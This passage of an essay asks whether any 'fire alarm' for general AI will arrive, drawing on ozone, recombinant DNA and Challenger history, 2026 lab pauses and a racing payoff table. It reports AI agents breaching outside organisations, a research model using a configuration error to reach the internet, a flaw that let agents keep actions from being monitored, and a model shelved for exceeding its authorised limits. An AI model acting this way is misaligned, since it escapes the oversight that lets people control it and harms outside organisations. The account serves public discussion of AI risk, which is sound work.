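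She then lists risks that people took seriously without any single alarm. A few scientists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, and other scientists opposed them up to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules. For ozone, the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong evidence that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. But the academy presumably investigated because some people were already worried.

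Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement on what to do, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Concern about AI grew without an alarm. By 2021 the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would destroy the world or do something equally bad. But a researcher can give that answer in a survey without changing their work.

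Grace also points out that people build alarms. A smoke detector empties a building only because somebody installed it and others decided beforehand what the sound would mean. An official can write a rule about when to evacuate months before any fire without looking frightened. For AI, she half-seriously proposes sirens in every building that would sound when a model called GPT-7 appears and stop only once the responsible authorities had checked that it was safe. A public statement can have a similar effect. She thinks a warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

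One reader replied that lacking an alarm can be harmful even though alarms are rare. A mechanism that creates common knowledge takes effort to set up, so most risks don't have one, and people often respond too late. The reader's examples included Covid-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them.

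The history of ozone supports both sides. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so a government did act on a forecast. But countries signed the international treaty only in 1987, after the hole had appeared and 13 years after two chemists published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, which is now recovering. If general AI follows a convincing sign by a year or two, concern could build as it did about CFCs and still come too late. Biologists reacted to recombinant DNA much faster, but they were a small group with little money at stake.

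### Responses to harm in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

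OpenAI responded by pausing training twice. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. After the September incident it paused training of its most capable models, blocked their internet access, and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

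On 22 October two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. These included a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI could act quickly because it had a specific fault to repair. Nobody first had to agree on how near general AI was. For the same reason, the pause ended once the company thought it had fixed the fault. A series of such incidents could lead to much better containment of AI agents without anyone preparing for general AI.

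OpenAI came closer to acting on an early warning when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision in late September, before the model's planned release in October. The tests measured how the model behaved, though, and a model can break its limits without being close to general AI.

### Responses to forecasts

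In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

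John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This was a deliberate attempt to create the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought no sign of general AI would provide. An engineer who had worried privately could now see that the chief scientist of OpenAI had signed too. But the statement could show only that people inside the industry were worried, and the public and the government might still disagree.

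Company leaders followed on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree, all endorsed the idea within nine hours. That fits Grace's account, in which the first person to speak up makes it easier for the next. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles dismissing such fears until general AI was almost complete. Their endorsement suggests either that he was wrong about them or that general AI is almost complete.

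An endorsement is easy to give, so what the companies did afterwards is better evidence. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted the company to meet a higher safety standard first, and it had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring.

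Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, so delaying its main product was more costly than signing a statement. The delay was still small. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of one doubling. Smaller research projects also continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time. He said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. The delay was also based on a forecast of what the next model might do, which is much narrower than a forecast about general AI.

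The US government has refused to slow AI development. In late September President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", and the voluntary White House Accord he signed days later does not limit the speed of development.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was the kind of rule Grace describes, written before any emergency, but Anthropic had set it for itself and so could change it.

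### When common knowledge is not enough

The employees who signed the letter blamed this behaviour on competition, which discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Embarrassment explains little of the behaviour. Whether an alarm could help depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show the benefit to one of them.

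| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races, small gain from racing alone | 2 | 1 |
| Company races, large gain from racing alone | 4 | 1 |

If the gain from racing alone is small, a company does best by matching its rival. Each would rather slow down if it expects the other to, so an alarm that both trusted could be enough to slow both down. Similarly, the students in the smoke-filled room would probably all have been glad to leave together.

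If the gain is large, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both then end up with 1 instead of 3, even if both understand this. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't help unless it changes what they stand to gain. For example, a fine of 2 for racing would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2 and the payoff when both race from 1 to −1, and both companies would then slow down.

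Amodei seems to think the second case is closer to the truth. UA.News reports that he considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants federal law to make every company comply. Under his proposals, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

A law like this could be the constructed alarm Grace has in mind, with the response agreed before the sign appears. RAND's doubts about automatic trip wires would still apply, because legislators may choose the wrong threshold. A US law would also leave foreign companies free to race. If those companies gained a lot by racing, American companies would have good reason to lobby to repeal the law. This is one argument for the international effort the employees requested.
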